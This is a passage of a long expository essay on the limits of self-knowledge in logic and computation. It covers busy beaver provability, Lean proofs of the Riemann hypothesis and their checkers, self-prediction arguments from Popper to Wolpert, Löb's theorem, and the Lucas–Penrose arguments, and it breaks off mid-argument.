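ZF can prove the value of BB(5) but, if it is consistent, not the value of BB(215). Whether it can prove the values in between is open. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF fails at 20 states and PA at 10. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, written in June 2025 after the record for six states had jumped twice in two weeks, he considered lowering the figure for ZF to 7, 8 or 9, but he told a commenter, "Truthfully I have no idea." The long running times of such small machines make the conjecture more plausible, since fast growth is one source of unprovability, as with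 Goodstein sequences. But this evidence is indirect, because ZF can prove that the record machines halt, and all the known machines that ZF can't settle were designed for that purpose.

### What the true value would prove

Suppose someone adds the true value of BB(215) to PA as the axiom "BB(215) = b". PA can verify that Reshetnikov's machine is still running after b steps. With the new axiom, PA can then prove that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent, even though PA is far weaker than ZF.

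The number b is too large to write down, but a shorter axiom could give the program of one 215-state machine and state that the machine halts and that no other 215-state machine that halts runs longer. The program has 430 entries with 861 possibilities each, so it fits in about 4,200 bits, or roughly half a kilobyte. From this axiom, PA could in principle derive b by computing each step until the machine halts.

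Oscar Cunningham, in a comment that Aaronson reproduces, pointed out that the values of larger busy beaver numbers make ever stronger axioms. For any consistent formal system, some machine halts only if that system is inconsistent. Adding the value of BB for machines of that size to PA as an axiom lets PA prove the system consistent. The right axioms exist, but no program can pick them out, because it would then be computing BB. Turing met the same difficulty in his chains of systems.

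A stronger system can also prove ZF consistent without using any busy beaver number. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) does this in the logic of the proof assistant Lean, assuming only that every statement is either true or false. The 215-state machine's behaviour is therefore provable in Lean but, if ZF is consistent, not in ZF.

### The Riemann and Goldbach machines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. In May 2016 Yuri Matiyasevich, O'Rear and Aaronson built a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false, as Aaronson reported in *Three announcements*. For ten years nobody knew whether it halts. Knowing the value of BB(744) would have settled the question in principle, by showing how long to run the machine before concluding that it never halts, but ZF cannot prove what that value is.

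On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The 744-state machine therefore runs forever. The value of BB(744) still can't be proved in ZF, because it depends on which 744-state machines halt, and some of them search for contradictions in ZF.

People cannot easily read the proof, so their confidence in it comes from checking it by computer. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) reports that a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture had passed both Lean and an independent checker that summer by exploiting a bug. For the Riemann proof, the Lean community used a new checker that has itself been formally proved correct. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing this checker after AI models had begun finding bugs in the existing ones. *Human Mathematicians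 Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the result a day after its release.

A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves open which axioms the hypothesis needs. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) proves that for a large class of statements, including every statement about whole numbers, Lean can prove exactly what ZFC can prove with an added axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Inaccessible cardinals are among the smaller large cardinals. The statement that the 744-state machine never halts is in this class and is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A Lean proof therefore shows that ZFC with the extra axiom proves the hypothesis, but it doesn't by itself show that ZFC alone does.

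Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes is still open. The machine that searches for a counterexample is much smaller than the Riemann machine. Yijun Leng verified a 27-state version in Lean, then found that two of its states were the same, which left 26 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). Blanchard and colleagues give the current figure as 25. Proving the value of BB(25) would require determining whether this machine halts, which would settle the conjecture. If the machine runs forever, nobody knows whether ZF can prove that it does.

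## Can an agent predict itself? The argument from 1950 on

Nobody knows whether the machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will ever stop, but anyone can find out what it does in its first million steps by running it. Self-prediction, an agent's forecast of its own future behaviour, depends on the same distinction. In 1950 the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine can predict its own future completely, even in a world without chance. Many later writers have argued for similar limits, often by analogy with Gödel or Turing. Their arguments draw on three obstacles that are easy to confuse:

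- Feedback: an agent that learns of a forecast can act against it.
- Cost: working out what an agent will do can take as long as waiting for the agent to do it.
- Uncomputability: no algorithm correctly answers every question of the form "will this agent ever stop?"

Only uncomputability is a limit of the kind Turing found, and it disappears once the question has a deadline.

### Popper's calculator

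Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the laws of physics and the position and velocity of every particle, and could therefore calculate the entire future. Popper asked whether a machine inside the world could do the same. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) distinguishes three arguments in Popper's 1950 paper. Two of them are about self-description: a machine cannot describe its own act of describing, and it cannot hold enough information about itself. For example, a machine that records the contents of its memory has to store the record there too, which makes the record out of date.

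The other argument uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Popper inferred that a machine cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer the question of whether the information it holds at that time is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a machine that answers every mathematical question with an error message, and that this part of its future would be easy to predict. A more general reply is that whether a machine prints a certain answer by noon is a question about finitely many steps, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a calculation from settling it.

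Popper had become more confident by 1957. In a preface quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he wrote of a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, "can possibly predict, by scientific methods, its own future results". The proof appears in his 1982 book, and the biologist John Maynard Smith called its conclusion reasonable in *The Open Universe*, a review of the book for the London Review of Books. Popper also argues in the book that nobody can measure the present exactly and that tiny errors can grow into large ones. This limit is real, but it affects weather forecasts as much as an agent's forecasts of itself.

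### A program that contains its own text

Popper was wrong if he thought that no machine can contain a complete description of itself. This Python program prints 50, which is the number of characters in its own text, counting the line break:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap, written `%r`, where the template belongs. The expression `s % s` fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which produces the exact text of both lines. The program then counts the characters. This avoids an infinite regress because the program uses the template twice, once as the pattern and once as the text to insert. The diagonal lemma works the same way, by substituting a formula's code into the formula itself.

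Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises this. For any computable task that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that performs the task on its own text. A real machine also has a changing memory, but without outside input, its program and starting memory determine every later state, so it can store the program and starting memory instead of a running record.

But an agent can have its own text without knowing the outcome of running it. Suppose it tries to predict itself by running a copy of itself to the end and reporting what the copy does. The copy runs another copy, which runs another, and so on. If the agent finished in T steps, its copy would also take T steps, and the agent would need at least one more step to report the result. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible, so the agent never finishes.

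An agent can simulate itself without this problem if the simulation lags behind. For example, it might simulate its thousandth step long after taking that step. In a 2025 paper on the idea that we live in a computer simulation, the physicist David Wolpert used the recursion theorem to argue that a computer could simulate a universe containing that same computer. But an agent can't use a simulation that always lags behind to predict what it will do.

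### Porridge or prunes

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, wanted to show that free choice does not require gaps in physical cause and effect. Suppose an observer knows everything about your brain, and you are about to choose between porridge and prunes. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay argued that the observer cannot write down a prediction and offer it to you "without fear of contradiction". Reading the prediction changes your brain, so your brain is no longer in the state the prediction was based on. If the observer adjusts the prediction to allow for this effect, they must then allow for the effect of the adjustment, and so on forever. MacKay credited the basic point to Popper.

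MacKay used it to separate voluntary actions from involuntary ones. A forecast that you are about to sneeze can still come true after you see it, but seeing a forecast of what you will choose for breakfast lets you reconsider. He accepted that the observer could still be right if the forecast was kept from you.

MacKay drew a stronger conclusion in *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), arguing that even an accurate secret prediction of your choice is not simply true. He reasoned that anyone would be right to believe the truth, but you would be wrong to believe the prediction. He called your choice "logically indeterminate" for you. Rummens and Cuypers object that on this view no statement about a future human action is true or false. Their objection seems right. If a sealed envelope contains the word "porridge" and you eat porridge, the forecast was true, even if opening the envelope early would have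 made it false.

MacKay's regress is also less general than he thought. With two options, there are only four ways to react to a forecast.

| If the forecast is porridge, you choose | If the forecast is prunes, you choose | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Porridge | Porridge | Porridge |
| Prunes | Prunes | Prunes |
| Porridge | Prunes | Either |
| Prunes | Porridge | Neither |

An observer who knows how you react to forecasts can look for one that will come true once you have heard it, instead of correcting one forecast after another. This fails only for the contrarian in the last row.

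Rummens and Cuypers write the general problem as P = f(P), where P is the forecast and f is the agent's reaction to it. Most possible reaction rules give this equation at least one solution, although Rummens and Cuypers suggest that such equations usually have none. With n options, the proportion of rules for which no forecast comes true is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is a quarter for two options and never exceeds about 37 per cent. Real agents don't choose their reactions at random, so we can't infer from this how common contrarians are.

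### Published forecasts that come true

MacKay gave an example that escapes the regress. Reading about your breathing rate might excite you and change the rate, but a scientist could calculate this effect and write down a rate that your breathing will then match. In the 1950s, there was a similar worry that publishing a forecast of an election or a price would change people's behaviour and so make accurate public forecasts impossible. Two papers had already answered it in 1954 with the same point MacKay made, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and one by the political scientist Herbert Simon.

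Suppose a pollster publishes the share x of the vote that a candidate will get, and some voters prefer to help whoever is behind. The candidate's actual share is then 0.6 − 0.2x. A forecast of 0.6 produces a result of 0.48. If the pollster publishes 0.48 instead, the result is 0.504. Two more corrections give 0.4992 and 0.50016. This is MacKay's regress, but here it settles down. The pollster can also skip it by solving

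x = 0.6 − 0.2x,

which gives 1.2x = 0.6, so x = 0.5. If the pollster publishes a forecast of 50 per cent, the candidate gets 50 per cent.

A solution exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the result only slightly. Let f(x) be the vote share that results when the forecast is x. Since a vote share lies between 0 and 1, f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1. Because f(x) − x is continuous, it must equal 0 for some x from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that x comes true. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

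A correct forecast can exist even if repeated corrections never converge on it. If a forecast of x produces a result of 1 − x, a pollster who starts from 0.6 and keeps correcting alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 forever, but a forecast of 0.5 comes true.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, pointed out that elections can violate the continuity condition at 50 per cent, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose 55 per cent of the electorate would vote for a candidate if the published forecast did not show the candidate winning, but supporters making up 10 per cent of the electorate would desert if it did. Then every forecast above 50 per cent produces a result of 45 per cent, and every other forecast produces 55 per cent, so no published forecast is right. If only 3 per cent of the electorate deserted, a forecast of 52 per cent would come true.

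A single contrarian choosing between porridge and prunes is an extreme case of such a jump, since there is no option in between. Forecasting a probability can help. Scriven thought that contrarians could defeat these forecasts too, by doing something (100 − r) per cent of the time whenever the forecast was r per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent would then be correct. To defeat every forecast of a probability, the agent's reaction has to jump, for example by always choosing porridge when the forecast probability of porridge is 50 per cent or less and never choosing it otherwise. A forecaster that randomises can handle even these jumps, an idea that reappears in idealised predictors called reflective oracles.

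None of this requires an uncomputable function. A lamp can make every forecast wrong if it is wired to switch on when the forecaster prints 0, meaning "off", and to switch off when it prints 1, meaning "on". Rummens and Cuypers imagine a forecaster that prints 0 if it can't find a correct answer. Everyone, including the forecaster, can then work out that the lamp will be on. But printing 1 would turn the lamp off, so the forecaster can know the outcome but can't print it where the lamp will react to it.

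Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, concludes that the paradox shows only the obvious fact that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it. That is fair for the lamp, since keeping the forecast from the lamp removes the obstacle to predicting it. An agent predicting itself can't hide the forecast from itself, but it doesn't have to act against it.

### A contrarian who copies the forecaster

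The philosopher Scriven thought he could make even secret forecasts impossible. His agent, which he called a "contrapredictive", wants above all to falsify whatever the predictor concludes. Nobody announces a forecast, but the agent has all the predictor's information and can work out its consequences before choosing.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that the agent will choose a particular option. The agent can draw the same conclusion, and it then picks a different option. So the conclusion was false, and some of the information must have been false too. Scriven concluded that correct information can't imply any prediction about the agent's choice. An agent with n options could also limit the predictor's chance of success to 1/n by choosing at random, but Scriven's argument doesn't rely on randomness. It would apply to a deterministic computer with the right program.

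Adding a second predictor would not change the argument if the agent also had that predictor's information. But Scriven noted that an agent can falsify only one prediction fewer than it has options. If the only options are porridge and prunes, and one person predicts porridge and another predicts prunes, one of them will be right.

Scriven compared his result to Gödel's theorem. He argued that more knowledge makes new predictions possible but also creates new impossible ones, just as a stronger formal system has a new unprovable statement. He took this to refute the idea that determinism implies predictability, though he thought exact explanations after the event were still possible.

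In 1966 the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in Scriven's argument. Their paper, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, points out that a predictor who fails for lack of time proves nothing about what is predictable in principle. The argument therefore works only if the predictor has enough time to finish and the agent has enough time to copy the prediction. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think both can have enough time at once, because how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

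In the simplest case, suppose the predictor has to simulate everything the agent does, which takes b steps, and then needs at least one more step to announce the result, so its total, a, is greater than b. If the agent also has to simulate everything the predictor does before choosing, b is greater than a. These can't both be true, so either the agent runs out of time and has to choose before it learns the prediction, or the predictor runs out of time and has to guess.

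Scriven's argument confuses two claims. The first is that for every predictor, there could be an agent with enough extra time to defeat it. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that there could be one agent that defeats every predictor. Similarly, in the halting problem, every candidate tester fails on its own version of *opposite*, but no single program defeats every tester.

Lewis and Richardson also consider an agent with no deadline, which postpones its choice until it has finished copying the prediction. No predictor with a fixed amount of time could reliably predict that agent's choice. But if the predictor can also wait, and each must see the other finish first, neither will ever finish.

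Rummens and Cuypers reply that if the predictor must produce its forecast at a fixed time and the agent sees it before acting, the agent can defeat the forecast however fast the predictor is. But this is the same case as the lamp, and Lewis and Richardson's objection still holds for forecasts that stay secret. Rummens and Cuypers also identify a different mistake in Scriven's proof. In a deterministic world, complete information does imply what the agent will do, even if nobody inside that world can derive it in time. This diagnosis is compatible with Lewis and Richardson's, because the step that fails is Scriven's assumption that the agent can work out every consequence of the information before it chooses.

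### What it costs to predict a decision

In 1965, the year of Scriven's essay, the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published a theorem that makes the role of time precise. Now called the time hierarchy theorem, it states that programs with sufficiently more time can solve problems that programs with less time cannot. For example, there are yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in about n³ steps for inputs of length n, but no program can solve in about n² steps.

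Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies their method to decisions. Each of his "deciders" is a program that must answer yes or no within a time limit that depends on the length of the program and the question. If it hasn't answered by then, that counts as no. A decider's answer is therefore computable, since one can run it until the limit, but finding the answer sooner is harder.

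Suppose a forecaster could always give a decider's answer within the decider's time limit, with a few steps to spare. Someone could then build a decider that runs the forecaster on the decider's own text and gives the opposite answer. This decider also meets its deadline, so the forecaster is wrong about it. Any forecaster that is right about every decider must therefore sometimes take at least about as long as the decider is allowed. This is the argument about *opposite* with a time limit added, and it shows that the task is slow rather than impossible.

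Lloyd thinks people feel free because they can't know their decisions any faster than they can make them, so the decisions seem open until they are made. The theorem proves less than that. It rules out a single fast method that works for every decider, but there may still be a fast method for a particular one. A program that counts to a billion and then prints "yes" is easy to predict without counting, and someone who has lived with you for twenty years may know what you will order while you are still reading the menu.

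Applying the conclusion to a particular person would require showing that there is no shortcut to predicting that person's decisions. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, calls processes without shortcuts "computationally irreducible" and suspects that human decisions are among them. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that he did not define the idea exactly. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed defining a function as irreducible if every efficient program that computes its value at n essentially has to compute its values at every number from 1 to n − 1 first. It is unclear how many functions meet this definition, let alone whether a human brain does.

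The theorem is also about the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a computer that runs a million times faster than the agent can take every step the agent takes and still finish first. The number of steps required is therefore a weaker obstacle for an outside observer than for an agent predicting itself, which has only its own hardware. An agent with no shortcut has to go through its whole decision process to learn what it will decide.

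Krumm and Müller doubt that the time a forecast takes has anything to do with free will. They imagine scanning the apartment of a cook, John Smith, one evening and using the data to simulate him on a computer locked in a safe. The computer correctly simulates what John does the next morning, when he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. If the simulation finished before breakfast, John might feel that his choice was not free. But if it finished after lunch, it would still have derived his choice from the previous evening's data, so the puzzle about his freedom would be the same.

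Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife to get the answer. If every successful simulation must contain something that corresponds to those thoughts, John can reasonably regard them as the source of his decision. They conjecture that this is true of most programs, but could not find a version they could prove.

### Will I ever stop?

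Lloyd also considers deciders without a deadline. A forecaster must report whether such a decider will answer "yes", answer "no", or never decide. No algorithm can always do this, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. The task is uncomputable, so a faster computer would not help.

The obstacle affects fewer agents than this suggests. An agent that always stops by midnight can correctly answer yes to "will I ever stop?" Whether one agent will stop in one situation is a single question, so it can't be undecidable. Only an infinite family of questions can be, such as whether Turing's universal machine will stop on each possible input. That machine can run any program, so answering all of those questions amounts to solving the halting problem.

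Even then, a forecaster can be right about many cases, though it must sometimes make mistakes or give no answer. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point in an essay on AI safety that discusses a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. The argument uses the halting problem to show that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it works as a calculator. People still build reliable calculators, because they only need to understand the program they are building.

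### Wolpert's inference devices

In 2008 Wolpert published a version of the limit that does not mention programs or speed. His "inference device" is anything with a setup, which determines the question it answers, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. It could be a computer, a measuring instrument or a person. The device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, it has a setup that guarantees the right conclusion.

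No device can infer everything. For example, no device can correctly answer the question "Will your conclusion on this occasion be no?" If it concludes yes, it is wrong because its conclusion isn't no. If it concludes no, it is wrong because the right answer was yes. An infinitely fast computer would have the same problem.

A second theorem shows that if two devices can be set up independently, at most one of them can infer the other's conclusion. If each could infer the other's, the first could be set up to answer "will the second conclude yes?" and the second to answer "will the first conclude no?" The first is right only if the two conclusions are the same, and the second only if they are different, so they can't both be right. This resembles Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven, in which the predictor and the agent can't both succeed, but Wolpert's argument needs no assumption about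 how long either device takes.

Wolpert's limit is closest to feedback. The device has to predict the opposite of its own prediction, even though the prediction doesn't have to be sent anywhere or cause anything. The limit doesn't involve an uncomputable function, and it doesn't prevent the device from being right about other things, including much of its own future.

### Three recent claims

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, turn Wolpert's result into a proposal for a laboratory experiment. A single photon would pass through an interferometer, a device that splits its path in two and then recombines the paths. A control setting would determine which of two detectors clicks. The controller would first run a predictor on a complete description of the experiment, including the controller itself,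 and then choose the setting that sends the photon to the detector that was not predicted. The recursion theorem guarantees that the experiment can contain its own description, so for every predictor with a deadline there is an experiment whose outcome it predicts incorrectly.

This is feedback, and Wani and colleagues acknowledge that quantum mechanics is not essential to it. Uncomputability isn't essential either, since a second predictor outside the experiment, with a slightly later deadline, could run the first one and reverse its answer. They propose blocking the route from the forecast to the control setting during the run, which also works for the lamp. They call a system with this safeguard "Gödel-safe", although nothing in the experiment is unprovable.

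In Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, the claim is that an agent cannot, in general, compute how far ahead it can predict. Ganguly combines incompleteness with chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an agent knows the starting conditions to within ε and can tolerate an error of δ, its forecasts are useful for a time

T = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)),

where λ measures how fast errors grow and C is a constant. For example, if errors grow tenfold every day and the agent can tolerate an error a thousand times larger than the initial one, T is three days when C is 1. An agent that knows these numbers can compute its own horizon, at least by this formula.

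Ganguly argues that finding the true horizon would require checking the forecast at every future time, which leads to the halting problem. But if the errors are certain to grow past δ, an agent that can simulate its surroundings accurately enough will find the first time its forecast fails after a finite search. Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's second theorem, but does not show how to turn a statement about the agent's forecasts into one about its consistency. The horizon may well be uncomputable in some environments, such as ones that can run any program, but this would be due to the halting problem, whether or not the environment is chaotic.

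Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty. They infer that no simple algorithm can predict whether a highly intelligent AI system will behave safely. If such an algorithm existed, the system could run it on itself and learn the outcome of its deliberation in advance. They say they have no proof of the first claim, but defend it by arguing that the only way to know the outcome is to weigh the reasons.

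Their argument is about how much computation self-prediction takes, and it has the same weakness as Lloyd's. Even if an agent can't predict its exact decision faster than it can make it, it may be able to predict some facts about that decision faster. A chess program that considers only legal moves may need an hour to choose one, but it can determine from its own code, before it starts, that the move will be legal.

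## What a reasoner can know about its own soundness, from 1951

An agent may want to know that whatever it proves is true. Gödel described a limit on this kind of self-trust in his 1951 lecture. Suppose someone writes down a definite list of axioms and rules, is certain that they are all correct, and claims that they contain all of mathematics. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* quotes Gödel's remark that such a person "contradicts himself". Anyone who is certain that the axioms are correct is also certain that they are consistent. But by the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind does not prove its own consistency, so the person knows some mathematics that the list leaves out.

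### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a statement H for which T proves "H if and only if Prov(⌜H⌝)". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves H, although it had seemed that H could instead be false and unprovable. This follows from a more general theorem: if T proves "if Prov(⌜S⌝), then S", then T proves S.

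To prove it, write □S for Prov(⌜S⌝), and suppose that T proves "if □S, then S". The diagonal lemma gives a statement L for which T proves "L if and only if (if □L, then S)". T then proves each of these lines:

1. If L, then (if □L, then S). This is half of the equivalence.
2. □(if L, then (if □L, then S)). T proves line 1, so it also proves that line 1 is provable.
3. If □L, then □(if □L, then S). T knows that it can combine a proof of "if A, then B" with a proof of A.
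4. If □L, then (if □□L, then □S). The reason is the same.
5. If □L, then □□L. T proves this for every statement.
6. If □L, then □S. This follows from lines 4 and 5.
7. If □L, then S. This follows from line 6 and the assumption.
8. L. This follows from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □L. T proves line 8, so it also proves that line 8 is provable.
10. S. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

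The proof of Löb's theorem resembles a well-known trick for proving that Santa Claus exists. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose C is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if C is true, Santa Claus exists, which is C itself. So C is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because it can define "provable" but not "true". If we replace "true" with "provable", the argument lacks the step from "S is provable" to S, which Löb's theorem assumes.

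The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. If T proves Con(T), which is "not □(0 = 1)", it also proves "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", because a conditional holds whenever its condition is false. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

Löb's theorem also applies to statements unrelated to consistency. PA is sound, so if it proved that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, then every Goodstein sequence would reach 0. But PA cannot prove this conditional, because by Löb's theorem it would then prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, which Kirby and Paris showed it cannot do. PA can prove "if PA proves 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2", but only because it proves 1 + 1 = 2.

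### Smullyan's reasoners

The logician Raymond Smullyan restated these theorems in terms of beliefs, in *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (1986), and the puzzle book *Forever Undecided*. His main character is a "reasoner of type 4", which meets these conditions:

- It believes every truth of propositional logic, and if it believes p and "if p, then q", it believes q.
- It believes that if it believes p and "if p, then q", it will believe q.
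- If it believes p, it believes that it believes p.
- It believes that if it believes p, it will believe that it believes p.

The reasoner visits an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and it believes these rules. A native says, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If the reasoner also believes that it is consistent, it can argue as follows. "Suppose I come to believe that the native is a knight. Then I will believe what the native said, that I never believe the native is a knight. But I will also believe that I do believe the native is a knight, so I will be inconsistent. I am consistent, so I will never believe that the native is a knight. That is what the native said, so the native is a knight."

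The reasoner now believes that the native is a knight, and believes that it believes this. It therefore also concludes that the native's statement was false and that the native is not a knight, which makes it inconsistent. So a consistent reasoner in this situation cannot believe that it is consistent. The reasoner could avoid the problem by doubting the rules of the island, but the problem cannot be avoided this way in a system of arithmetic, because the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence that works like the native's statement.

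Löb's theorem also has a version about beliefs. Suppose a doctor whom the reasoner trusts says that a cure will work if the reasoner believes it will. This alone gives the reasoner no grounds for believing in the cure. But if the reasoner can form a statement equivalent to "if I ever believe this statement, the cure will work", it can follow Löb's proof and conclude that the cure will work. Since the reasoner then believes in the cure, the cure will work if the doctor was right.

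Smullyan calls a reasoner "modest" if it believes "if I believe p, then p is true" only when it already believes p. By Löb's theorem, every type 4 reasoner that can form self-referential statements is modest. The reasoner may have no false beliefs, but it cannot believe this about itself in general. Ahrenbach (2024) notes that the standard logics of belief and knowledge do not account for this problem. KD45, the standard logic of belief, has the agent's consistency as an axiom, and the agent believes every axiom.

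The result depends on Smullyan's conditions. In *Peano's Smart Children*, Visser (1989) studied self-correcting systems that prove the same theorems as PA but can also prove their own consistency. Rosser's notion of proof, under which a proof doesn't count if a smaller number codes a refutation, works similarly. By Löb's theorem, any notion of proof that lets a system prove its own consistency must lack at least one of the three properties used in the theorem's proof. For example, a reasoner that drops a conclusion when it conflicts with an earlier one can't count on believing everything that follows from its beliefs.

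A type 4 reasoner has infinitely many beliefs, which Smullyan admits would require "something like immortality". But *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes a version for ordinary people. Suppose a program can determine which arithmetical statements you accept, and these statements are consistent with PA. Together with PA, they form a formal system. If you accept that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from this system, then by Löb's theorem it does follow, which contradicts the supposition. This assumes you think of your beliefs as the ones this program picks out. If you don't know which program that is, you can still think your beliefs are consistent.

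### The argument that the mind is not a machine

Gödel concluded that either no machine matches the human mind in mathematics or some arithmetical problems are forever beyond the mind. This is now known as Gödel's disjunction. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued that the incompleteness theorems prove the first half. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* explains that the question is whether some machine has the same mathematical output as the mind. A machine might match that output even if the mind works in a completely different way.

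Lucas argued in 1961 that for any machine that does arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot prove but a human mathematician can see to be true. Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes a 1996 talk in which Lucas presented the argument as a challenge. A "mechanist", who thinks that minds are machines, offers a formal system T as a model of Lucas's mind. Lucas asks whether T is consistent. If the mechanist cannot vouch for its consistency, T is not a plausible model, because an inconsistent system proves every statement. If the mechanist does, T's Gödel sentence is true and T cannot prove it. Lucas can assert this sentence, so T does not model his mind.

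This version is stronger than it first appears. Lucas only has to examine the machine the mechanist proposes, not every possible machine. Adding the Gödel sentence to T doesn't help the mechanist, because the new system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas doesn't have to prove that T is consistent, because the mechanist has already asserted it.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found the gap in arguments of this kind in 1960. We can prove only that if T is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true. T can prove this too, and the usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem depends on it. To conclude that G is true, Lucas needs to know that T is consistent, and the mechanist's assurance doesn't prove that it is. If Lucas may use that assurance as a premise, a machine may as well, and T with the premise Con(T) proves G in one step. The machine is then no longer T, but T was supposed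 to model what Lucas could prove before the mechanist gave him the new premise.

Lucas also has to be right every time about whether a system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false, so if Lucas judges even one such system to be consistent, he will assert a falsehood. No algorithm can tell which systems are consistent, and assuming that Lucas can tell without one assumes what he wants to prove. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski went further and showed that Lucas's method leads to an inconsistent arithmetic.

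Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He started from the premise that mathematicians accept a proof because they understand why it is correct, and do not think they are blindly following rules too complicated to grasp. So if they did use an algorithm, they should be able to identify it and see that it is sound. They would then know that its Gödel sentence is true, although the algorithm cannot produce it. As *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) reports, Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use any procedure they could know to be sound.

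This conclusion is hard to fault, and it is close to what Gödel had said about the person with the list of axioms. But it doesn't follow that mathematicians use no algorithm. They might use one that they could not recognise as their own, or one whose soundness they could never establish. An accurate description of what a mathematician's brain does might be far too long for anyone to check, even if every proof the mathematician accepts seems obvious to them.

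Penrose's 1994 book contains another argument, meant to avoid this objection. Suppose I am the formal system F. I prove only truths, so F is sound. If I add the axiom "I am F", the enlarged system is sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true. I derived this sentence from the assumption that I am F, so the enlarged system proves it. But no sound system can prove its own Gödel sentence, so I am not F.

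In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner points out that this argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply even to statements containing those notions. Such notions can lead to contradictions that have nothing to do with machines. In the Knower paradox, for example, a sentence N is equivalent to "I do not know N". If I knew N, it would be true, and so I would not know it. I therefore don't know N, so N is true. But I have just proved N, so I know it. Koellner constructed a consistent system that includes such notions of truth and provability. It proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument does not work in it.

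### A machine that cannot know which machine it is

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a more careful conclusion from Lucas's argument. If I am a machine, know which machine I am, and know that everything I can prove is true, a contradiction follows. Lucas concluded that I am not a machine, but Benacerraf argued that I might be a machine and be unable to know which one.

The logician William Reinhardt made this precise in the 1980s by adding a sign K, for "the agent knows that", to the language of arithmetic. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, lists the axioms:

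- E1: The agent knows every logically valid statement.
- E2: If the agent knows "if A, then B" and knows A, it knows B.
- E3: If the agent knows A, then A is true.
- E4: If the agent knows A, it knows that it knows A.

The agent also knows these axioms and the axioms of PA. K applies to statements rather than to their code numbers. The diagonal lemma therefore cannot produce a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", so the axioms avoid the Knower paradox.

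There are two ways to express the idea that the agent is a machine. Let A(n) be any statement about a number n.

- There is a program e such that the agent knows that e prints exactly the numbers n for which the agent knows A(n).
- The agent knows that there is some program that prints exactly the numbers n for which the agent knows A(n).

The stronger condition requires the agent to know which program e is the right one, rather than only that one exists. An agent that knows its own program can satisfy this condition for every A(n), because it can work out e from that program. Reinhardt showed that satisfying the condition for every A(n) contradicts the axioms.

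For example, let A(n) be the statement that program n never prints n. Suppose the agent knows that program e prints exactly the numbers n for which the agent knows A(n). Does program e ever print e?

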